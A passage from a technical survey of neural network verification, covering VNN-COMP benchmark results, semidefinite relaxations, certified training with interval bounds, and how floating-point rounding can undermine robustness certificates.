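| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares don't describe a typical image or network, because the organisers of each benchmark chose its tasks. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple CROWN-like method could easily verify, as well as images for which an attack succeeded. Without this filtering, α,β-CROWN would probably have decided more than 61.5 per cent of the vision transformer tasks, the lowest share in the table.

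The scoring can also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and penalise a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. ACT may be right, but the benchmark contains few if any counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

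The results also suggest that the bound from proofs takes more work to improve than the bound from attacks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a quick attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It refuted 1,007 properties, not far short of the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544, compared with the winner's 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and gave 14 wrong answers, so the lack of splitting isn't the only reason for the difference.

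Vibecheck came second. Two researchers built it in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 tasks and gave no wrong answers.

More time doesn't always help. In preparation for one benchmark, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 tasks. The networks had been trained to be easier to verify, but about 5 per cent of the tasks were still undecided, and for the worst network the figure was 14 per cent.

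### Tighter relaxations instead of more cases

A verifier can also spend its time on a tighter relaxation, so it needs fewer splits or none. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies *doubly non-negative* relaxations, which track products of neuron values.

They start from an exact description of ReLU. Write the neuron's input as z = p − q, where p and q are both at least 0 and their product pq is 0. Then p is the neuron's output. The condition pq = 0 makes the problem hard, and the relaxation deals with it as follows:

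1. Collect all the variables in a list v and replace each product of two variables with an entry of a matrix Z. The condition pq = 0 now says that one entry of Z is 0, which is a linear condition.
2. In the exact problem, Z contains the products of a single list with itself. Such a matrix is always positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. An ordinary *semidefinite relaxation* keeps this property but allows other matrices that have it.
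3. The variables are never negative, so their products aren't either. The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires every entry of Z to be at least 0.

The extra condition rules out more impossible combinations, so the lower bound is at least as high as the semidefinite one. But computing it requires a matrix whose number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. In a test with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, a standard solver ran out of memory.

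Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation by writing Z as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. But the smaller problem can have several local minima, and a solver may stop at the wrong one. The value there may be higher than the network's true minimum, so it is not a proved lower bound. To rule this out, they search for a certificate that the solver has found the lowest value the relaxation allows.

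On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method matched the exact minimum in 95 per cent of cases. On wider and deeper networks, it found the relaxation's true optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the network's shape, and never certified a wrong one. But all these networks were tiny and untrained. The search for a certificate is also still as large as the problem the method was meant to avoid, so the method is fast but can't yet prove its results quickly.

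Ordinary semidefinite relaxations also scale poorly. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit for these at about 10,000 neurons, while linear relaxations scale to millions. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite relaxations to derive better linear bounds, and its tests include a network with 2.47 million parameters. Chiu and colleagues' own method, which keeps the tilted sets that the weights produce, can also be combined with branch and bound. On five image classifiers, it proved a larger share of images robust than earlier methods did, by 17 to 57.5 percentage points without branch and bound and by 27 to 63.5 with it.

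### Integrals bounded from both sides

For some quantities, such as an integral, which is a single number, outer approximations alone give both sides of the certificate. If a function stays between two values on a box, its integral there lies between those values times the box's volume, and adding these bounds over all the boxes bounds the whole integral. For x² on [0, 1], four equal parts give bounds of 0.219 and 0.469 around the true value of 1/3, and eight parts halve the gap.

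Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, use this idea to compute *norms* of a network, which measure the overall size of its outputs or derivatives. Like the integrals in Damircheli's work on obstacle problems, these norms can measure how badly a network violates a differential equation. Their method, AdaQuad, works in rounds:

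1. Use interval arithmetic to bound the network, and if necessary its first and second derivatives, on every box.
2. Add up the lower and upper bounds on the integral.
3. Select boxes that together account for a fixed share of the gap, split them, and repeat.

Gründler and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the gap by at least a fixed factor. For ReLU networks, the method can also check whether the network is linear on a box and, if so, integrate it exactly there.

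Unlike branch and bound, the method can't discard a box just because its values are far from a minimum, since every box contributes to the integral. With equal boxes and first-order bounds, halving the gap takes 2ⁿ times as many boxes for n inputs. The published experiments have one or two inputs.

### Compact proofs for small transformers

Checking every possible input gives a network's exact accuracy, but takes too long when there are many inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked how much an explanation of how the network works can shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short sequence and compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on their accuracy.

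Each input is a sequence of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. The trained networks mostly attend to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore cover many sequences at once by bounding the worst effect the smaller numbers could have. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation of the network gave tighter bounds.

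The main obstacle was small, apparently random deviations from the explanation. They largely cancel in the network, but a short proof has to assume they all push in the harmful direction. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way when it adds up absolute values.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to other small networks, which learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran about three times as fast as checking every pair of rearrangements, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. With only 14,400 pairs, checking them all is still feasible.

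### The largest networks with informative bounds

VGG16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network whose size the VNN-COMP organisers list. The 18 proved properties concern small changes to particular images, affecting anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The proofs don't show that the classifier is robust on most images or to larger changes.

Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 tasks undecided. Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary.

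Results for language are more limited. One benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises a medical question, or a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, after someone rephrases it. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier then checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters on a box of such lists. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 tasks within the limit of 20 seconds each, but its proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs.

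## Can a network be trained so that its bounds are tight?

Training can make even plain interval bounds almost exact, because a network's designer can choose a different function, or different weights for nearly the same one, whereas a numerical analyst usually has to bound the function they are given. However, networks trained this way classify ordinary images less accurately.

A network with one input x shows how much the choice of weights matters. It should answer yes when x lies strictly between −1 and 1, and no otherwise. If a positive output means yes, both of these networks do this correctly:

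- **A:** 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
- **B:** 1 − 5·ReLU(x − 0.8) − 5·ReLU(−x − 0.8)

For x in [−0.75, 0.75], the output of network A is at least 0.25, but IBP only proves that it is at least −0.5, because it allows both ReLUs to be large at once. In network B, both ReLUs return 0 on this interval, so IBP gives exactly 1. The two networks give the same answer to every input, but around x = 0, IBP can prove that the answer is yes for a radius of up to 0.5 in network A and up to 0.9 in network B.

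### Putting the bounds into the loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when the network does badly. For a classifier, the usual loss on an image is ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …), with one margin m for each rival class. Training on interval bounds replaces these margins with proved ones:

1. Form the input box around a training image.
2. Use IBP to compute a lower bound on each margin over the box.
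3. Put these bounds into the loss. With a single rival, a bound of −2 gives a loss of 2.13, and a bound of 2 gives 0.13.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. IBP consists of matrix multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, so ordinary training software can compute this direction.

The loss from step 3 is at least as high as the true loss on any image in the box. *Adversarial training* instead uses the loss on an altered image that an attack has found, and that loss can't exceed the highest loss in the box.

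*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced training on bounds from several kinds of sets, including boxes and simplified zonotopes. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) concentrated on intervals, the simplest kind, and its version became the basis for most later work.

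A full-sized input box is no use at the start of training, because random weights can widen it about tenfold per layer. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased the box's radius from zero over hundreds of passes through the training images, while gradually shifting the emphasis in the loss from the ordinary margins to the proved ones. Later researchers often left out the gradual shift in the loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that restoring it improved the results of the older methods.

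### Tightness and its price

Tightness is 1 when the IBP box is as small as possible and falls towards 0 as the box gets looser. Mao and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, training on interval bounds raises the tightness of a network without activations.

Tight bounds restrict what a network can compute. As noted earlier, IBP is exact for two layers without activations only if all nonzero paths between each input and output have the same sign. If no weight is zero, one sign per input and one per output then determine the signs of all the network's overall coefficients. With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, the designer can choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely. Even the 45-degree rotation from the section on layer-by-layer growth breaks this rule, because three of its four coefficients are positive and the rule requires an even number.

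Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network is correct and robust. The two column groups show results for pixel changes of up to 2/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range.

| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness, 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
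|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

The methods in the middle combine attacks with bounds. COLT doesn't use interval bounds, IBP-R uses them only as a mild penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around an altered image that an attack found. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

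At both radii, ordinary accuracy falls as tightness rises. Certified accuracy is higher for the tighter networks at 8/255, but at 2/255 it is highest for a network whose IBP boxes are about 30 times too wide. The verifier used after training can still certify this network's predictions because it computes much tighter bounds than IBP and can also split cases.

SABR's smaller box may miss the worst image, so its loss is no longer a proved upper bound. The final proof is still sound, because a verifier produces it after training. Another method, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gave the IBP loss a weight of 0.4 per cent for changes of 2/255 and 50 per cent for 8/255.

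The network's depth and width matter too. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on interval bounds and measured how many training images IBP itself could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks can represent more functions. Widening the layers, up to 16 times the standard width, kept raising the share, but by less and less. On test images, wider networks had higher certified accuracy in all but one of 11 comparisons, usually by less than one percentage point.

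Width helps partly because narrow layers enlarge boxes. A network without activations can compress images that vary in only 100 directions into a layer of 100 neurons and then restore every image perfectly. But if those directions are random and there are many pixels, the smallest box around the restored images is about 8 times as wide as the input box, and the IBP box is about 64 times as wide.

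### Why looser bounds often train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether replacing loose interval bounds with more precise ones during training gives better networks. They trained the same small digit classifier with five bounding methods, for pixel changes of up to 0.3. They scored each method's precision by how many images it could certify on an ordinary network over a range of radii, so a higher score means tighter bounds.

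| Bounds used in training | Precision score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (affine arithmetic with slope 0) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (CROWN with IBP for hidden neurons) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

This must be a problem with the search for the weights, not with the bounds themselves. HBox is never looser than IBP, so it certifies at least as many images on any fixed network, including the best network for IBP. If training always found the best weights, hBox would certify at least as many images as IBP.

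Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles. The first is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Consider ReLU(x + w) for x in [−1, 1], where training adjusts w:

- **w = 0:** CROWN uses the lower line 0 and gets a lower bound of 0, which is exact.
- **w just above 0:** the neuron's input now reaches further above zero than below it. CROWN therefore switches to the lower line x + w, and the bound drops to almost −1.

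The slope of the loss does not reveal this drop. Just above w = 0, it points towards larger w, and the bound returns to 0 only at w = 1. IBP gives the exact bound of 0 at all these values of w.

DeepZ has no such jumps, but it has the second obstacle, *sensitivity*. Its slope for an unstable ReLU, u/(u − l), is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and every later layer builds new ratios on top of these. Suppose training shifts the first layer's weights by δ in a fixed direction. IBP bounds are then piecewise linear in δ. For a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and 100 outputs, the bounds from DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials whose degree could be as high as 60,000. Such functions can have many local minima in which training gets stuck.

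To test the effect of jumps, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP's bounds. Widening every interval before a ReLU by 1.5 at each end reduced certified accuracy to 77.3 per cent, from about 85 per cent with almost no widening. They then let the widening vary between 0 and 1.5, with frequent jumps. This made the bounds tighter than constant widening did, but accuracy fell to 11.3 per cent, about the same as always predicting one digit. With only a few jumps, accuracy was 79.6 per cent, higher than with constant widening, so tighter bounds did help when the loss was easy enough to optimize.

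Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the tight bounds and changed the search. They averaged the loss over small random changes to all the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens shallow local minima. Using a version of this that still follows slopes, they reversed the ranking:

| Bounds used in training | Certified accuracy, ordinary training | Certified accuracy, smoothed loss |
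|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.88% |

This is strong evidence that the shape of the loss causes much of the puzzle. But the practical gain was small, with the best smoothed result only 0.65 points above ordinary IBP training. The size of the random changes also has to be chosen carefully. In one test, a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, while one ten times as large made the loss almost flat.

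Careful tuning can also change the ranking. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 60.94 per cent with a method that starts with CROWN-IBP bounds and can shift towards IBP, against 55.99 per cent for IBP alone. At 8/255, IBP did better, with 35.35 per cent against 34.41 per cent. The best settings used more of the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds at 2/255 and relied almost entirely on IBP at 8/255.

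### Which networks can intervals certify?

High tightness reduces accuracy in practice, but networks with tight interval bounds can in theory approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any such function f and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every input box in the set are within δ of the lowest and highest values of f on that box.

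The construction divides the values of f into evenly spaced levels and adds up one step-like subnetwork for each level. A step returns 0 where f is clearly below its level and 1 where f is clearly above it. On a given input box, IBP returns exactly 1 for levels well below the range of f, exactly 0 for levels well above it, and [0, 1] for levels in between. All the steps have positive weights, so the widths of their intervals add up to roughly the width of the true range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to other activations, including tanh. Neither result implies that the network is small or that training will find it.

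The same three researchers later proved two negative results. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show that:

- **For networks of any depth:** given any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.
- **For networks with one hidden layer:** given any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, each 2 or more apart, that no such network can classify with interval-proved robustness at radius α. The number of points needed is at most proportional to 1/α.

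The first negative result is compatible with the existence theorem because the choices come in a different order. In the existence theorem, we choose a network to suit an error that is already fixed. The negative result starts with a fixed network, for which we can then choose a specification that interval arithmetic cannot prove.

Networks A and B illustrate this. Both belong to a family of networks in which the factor 5 is replaced by any s ≥ 1 and the offset 0.8 by 1 − 1/s. Every network in the family answers yes at 0 and no at −2 and 2, and is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. IBP can prove this only for radii below 1 − 1/(2s). Choosing s = 100 therefore lets IBP prove robustness at a radius of 0.99, but not at 0.999, where the network is also robust. A larger s would let IBP prove robustness at 0.999, but the proof would still fail at radii closer to 1.

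The result for one hidden layer fixes the radius before anyone chooses the network, so depth explains it rather than the order of choices. Boxes of radius α < 1 around the points don't overlap, so a continuous function can be 1 on the boxes of one class and −1 on those of the other. By the existence theorem, some ReLU network approximates this function closely enough for IBP to certify every box. That network must have more than one hidden layer.

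### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives the highest certified accuracies reported in the three 2026 comparisons of training methods, and an older result for a special architecture. Pixel changes are again given as fractions of the brightness range.

| Images | Largest change | Training method | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 99.25% | 98.53% |
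| MNIST | 0.3 | IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | Earlier work | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 28.17% | 13.96% |

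*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. A second network learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on altered images, while an IBP loss keeps the second network's bounds tight. CC-Dist is similar but matches the values in the last hidden layer. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has a design that guarantees no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. De Palma notes that extra generated training images can improve SortNet's result.

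In CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that retuned the known methods, the best ReLU networks reached certified accuracies of 64.41 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.41 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 27.73 per cent on TinyImageNet. Since then, certified accuracy has risen by almost three points on TinyImageNet but by less than one point in each CIFAR-10 setting. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues used plain IBP and came within half a point of AD-CERT, and results from repeated training runs can vary by about that much.

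All these figures may also be somewhat too high. Researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they report results on, and both De Palma and Kaulen and colleagues did so to keep their results comparable. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, they got worse combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy in almost every case. They took these images from the training set, so part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

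Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and the share of images still classified correctly under a strong attack is an upper bound. Melis and colleagues report both for AD-CERT and the teacher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. AD-CERT's bounds are 65.08 and 68.39 per cent. The teacher's upper bound is 72.41 per cent, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher may well be the more robust network, and it classifies 88.67 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 79.21 per cent for AD-CERT. Training on bounds narrowed the gap by about 69 points, mostly by raising the lower bound, but it also lowered the upper bound by four points.

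## Do the guarantees survive floating-point arithmetic?

Most verifiers prove statements about exact real-number arithmetic, but when a network runs, it rounds almost every result. In ordinary networks that use 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors are usually too small to matter. But the proofs don't rule out larger errors, and someone who controls the weights can cause them. A guarantee about the running network therefore also needs a bound on the rounding errors.

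### The order of summation

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits. Near 10¹⁶ the numbers it can represent are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. The result of a sum then depends on the order:

- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0
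- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1

Outward rounding relies on *directed rounding*, in which the processor rounds down for a lower endpoint and up for an upper one. In the first order above, the sum lies in [10¹⁶, 10¹⁶ + 2], and subtracting 10¹⁶ leaves [0, 2]. This interval contains both the exact answer, 1, and the 0 that an ordinary program returns.

In the second order every step is exact, so the interval is [1, 1]. This also correctly bounds the exact answer, but a program that uses the first order returns 0, which lies outside the interval. Directed rounding therefore proves bounds on the answer in real arithmetic. The bounds also cover a program's output if the program performs the same operations in the same order, with at least the verifier's precision.

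### Ideal, verified and deployed networks

The same weights can describe three different objects. The *ideal network* is a function in exact arithmetic. The *verified network* is the calculation inside the verifier, which has its own rounding errors. The *deployed network* is the program that runs on particular hardware. Directed rounding ensures that the verifier's bounds contain the ideal network's outputs, but the deployed network can still differ from both the ideal and verified networks.

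Activation functions can also behave differently in floating-point arithmetic than in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029. A verifier that evaluates it at the two ends of an interval with ordinary rounding can therefore miss its largest computed value. Directed rounding avoids this error by rounding the denominator down and the quotient up.

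The order of operations in a deployed network may not be fixed. *TAO* (2025) lists several causes, including the order in which hardware adds partial sums, software that merges operations, and changes in scheduling. Some systems remove this variation, but they run slower and take engineering effort. *TorchLean* (2026) adds that the network's meaning can also change when developers export it from the training software to the verifier. To prevent this, it uses a single representation for both running and verifying the network.

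*No Soundness in the Real World* shows how an attacker could use these differences. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behavior in a particular deployment. They tested several well-known verifiers and misled all of them. They also proved that interval arithmetic and its variants can correctly bound the ideal network without bounding the deployed one.

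They argue that guarantees for the deployed network require much more computation. Checking every order is impractical, since there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. A worst-case error bound covers all the orders, but it can be wide. For the three numbers above, the standard bound allows any result within about 4.4 of the correct answer.

Another option is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks with neural network code, including networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11 per cent of the tasks and a wrong one on 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

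### JET and wrong verdicts in current tools

Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (July 2026) presents JET, a solver that uses directed rounding on graphics processors. JET passes intervals forward from the inputs and backward from the property's violation, and splits the input box when the bounds are inconclusive. It also evaluates the network at the midpoint of each box to look for a counterexample.

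One experiment compared JET with four other tools on nine tasks from a benchmark whose correct answers are known by construction. Each tool had five minutes per task. The attacks that some tools use to find witnesses were switched off so that the test would depend on the solvers themselves.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
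| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong verdicts were false proofs, where a tool reported that a property held although a counterexample existed. PyRAT controls rounding on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't offer directed rounding. The safe version was slow because it had to switch rounding modes often.

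These results don't show how often the tools fail in normal use. α,β-CROWN answered every task in this benchmark correctly in the 2025 competition with attacks switched on. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but they didn't repeat the failed calculations at higher precision, which would have helped rule out other software faults. JET made no errors, but its plain intervals were too loose or its search was too slow for seven of the nine tasks.

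Tsao and Talbot also tested Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on a system of equations with six unknown angles. An interval solver gave guaranteed bounds on a solution, and three of Gurobi's six values fell outside them by a few times 10⁻¹⁴. Gurobi's answer is very accurate for a point estimate, but it isn't a proof, and some verifiers depend on solvers of this kind to complete their proofs.

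### False certificates in ordinary and altered networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a much simpler kind of proof. If a margin can change by at most L per unit of straight-line distance, an input whose margin exceeds Lε is robust throughout the ball of radius ε around it.

An existing, formally verified certifier produced the proofs. It computes with exact fractions, so rounding in the certifier could not cause a false certificate. Murray found that the bound L, although conservative, did not always leave enough room for the deployed network's rounding errors.

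The first search looked for false certificates at any radius, in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. It found 30 for each network and number format. The table also gives the largest relative error from rounding one result, and that error multiplied by 784, an approximate bound on the relative error of a sum of 784 positive terms.

| Format | Error per operation | Times 784 | Radii of the false certificates |
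|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0005 | 0.38 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Researchers normally use far larger radii for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3. At those radii, Murray attacked every certified test image in 32-bit arithmetic and found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors about a million times while leaving the ideal network almost unchanged. The MNIST network still classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent. The other two networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The certifier could not detect the alteration because it examines only the ideal network.

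| Images | Radius | False certificates found, ordinary network | False certificates found, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25% of certified images) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

These counts are lower bounds, because an attack can miss misclassified images.

### A certificate that includes rounding errors

The obvious repair would be a larger L, but no value is large enough. Rounding can make the computed output jump between two inputs however close together they are. Murray therefore uses L only for the ideal network and handles rounding separately:

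1. Start with the computed margin at x. The exact margin there is lower by at most E₁, a bound on the effect of rounding at x.
2. Moving anywhere else in the ball lowers the exact margin by at most Lε.
3. At the new input, the computed margin is lower than the exact one by at most E₂, a bound on the effect of rounding anywhere in the ball.

The certificate is valid if the computed margin at x exceeds Lε + E₁ + E₂.

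The method finds E₁ and E₂ by bounding the rounding error after each layer. Each layer multiplies the earlier error by little more than the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, then adds its own rounding error. This new error depends on |W|, because a proof can't assume that rounding errors cancel. IBP multiplies these absolute values from layer to layer, but here they mainly affect the new errors. The method also proves that no value becomes too large for the number format.

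The error bounds hold for every order of summation. They assume that each operation follows the usual rounding rules, but TensorFlow, a common software library, replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero. Murray therefore ran the networks with separate code. A variant of the theory also covers TensorFlow's behaviour, with very little drawback in 32-bit arithmetic.

Before deployment, one can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how much the 32-bit values differ at x. This tightens the error bounds without weakening the proof. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for six networks, including classifiers of particle physics data (HIGGS) and of handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST).

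| Network | Exact arithmetic only | With rounding bounds | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Most of the lost certificates probably concern inputs that are robust but whose margins don't exceed the worst-case rounding error. The new method rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing for the altered networks at the standard radii.

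CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large relative to the certified radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while Lε grows with the radius. The length of an input plus the radius is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. The allowance for rounding averaged 1.09 times Lε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times Lε on EMNIST.

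The calculation takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after seconds to minutes of preparation per network. Murray also tested GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that allows for rounding. Even with some of the 32-bit rounding errors left out, GPUPoly's verified accuracy on four of the five image networks fell to between 1 and 70 per cent of its exact-arithmetic value. Murray's method kept at least 76 per cent of its exact-arithmetic value on all five. The comparison favours Murray's method somewhat, because the networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

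Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is ordinary Python code without such a proof. The theory also excludes activations that round, such as tanh and sigmoid.

### Rounding as part of the result

In interval numerics, a computed interval counts as an enclosure only if it accounts for rounding. Neumaier describes two ways to do this in Taylor model software. Eckmann and colleagues made every polynomial coefficient a narrow interval and published their code in 1984. COSY uses ordinary numbers as coefficients and corrects for their rounding errors afterwards.

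Neumaier considered rounding errors "completely immaterial" for many problems with wide input intervals. But when the input's uncertainty is close to the rounding level, he wanted either a theoretical analysis or a thorough comparison with another implementation. In his wider criticism of claims about Taylor models, he also objected that a published recipe for bounding polynomials gave no details about rounding.

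Network verification is only now adopting a similar convention. Verifiers commonly receive their tasks in VNN-LIB, a language for stating properties of networks. Its first version did not let users specify the arithmetic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the second version, which requires a number type for every input and output. A query that declares 32-bit numbers is about the network as computed in 32-bit arithmetic. A user who chooses the type "real" lets the solver use exact arithmetic and acknowledges that the answer may be wrong for the program that runs.

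This makes the question precise but no easier to answer. ONNX, the usual file format for networks, still has no formal definition of what a stored network computes, so Roy and colleagues leave that definition to be supplied separately for each version of ONNX.

### When the margins are large enough

Many practitioners can reasonably reply that rounding errors are far smaller than the margins. Murray's results support this for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic at standard radii. In that setting, a false certificate would require rounding errors larger than the slack in the proof, and the attacks produced no such case.

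The reply is weaker when a verifier's bounds are almost exact, because they leave little slack to absorb rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed false proofs for two verifiers by searching for inputs almost exactly ε from a decision boundary. Branch and bound also spends most of its time on cases whose smallest margin is close to zero, where a small rounding error can change the verdict.

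The assumption also fails if an untrusted supplier provides the network. Accuracy tests don't reveal the problem, since the altered networks performed almost as well as the originals. A proved bound on the rounding error can replace the assumption. For example, if a verifier proves a margin of at least 0.2 and rounding can change it by at most 0.001, the deployed margin is at least 0.199.

### Low-precision networks

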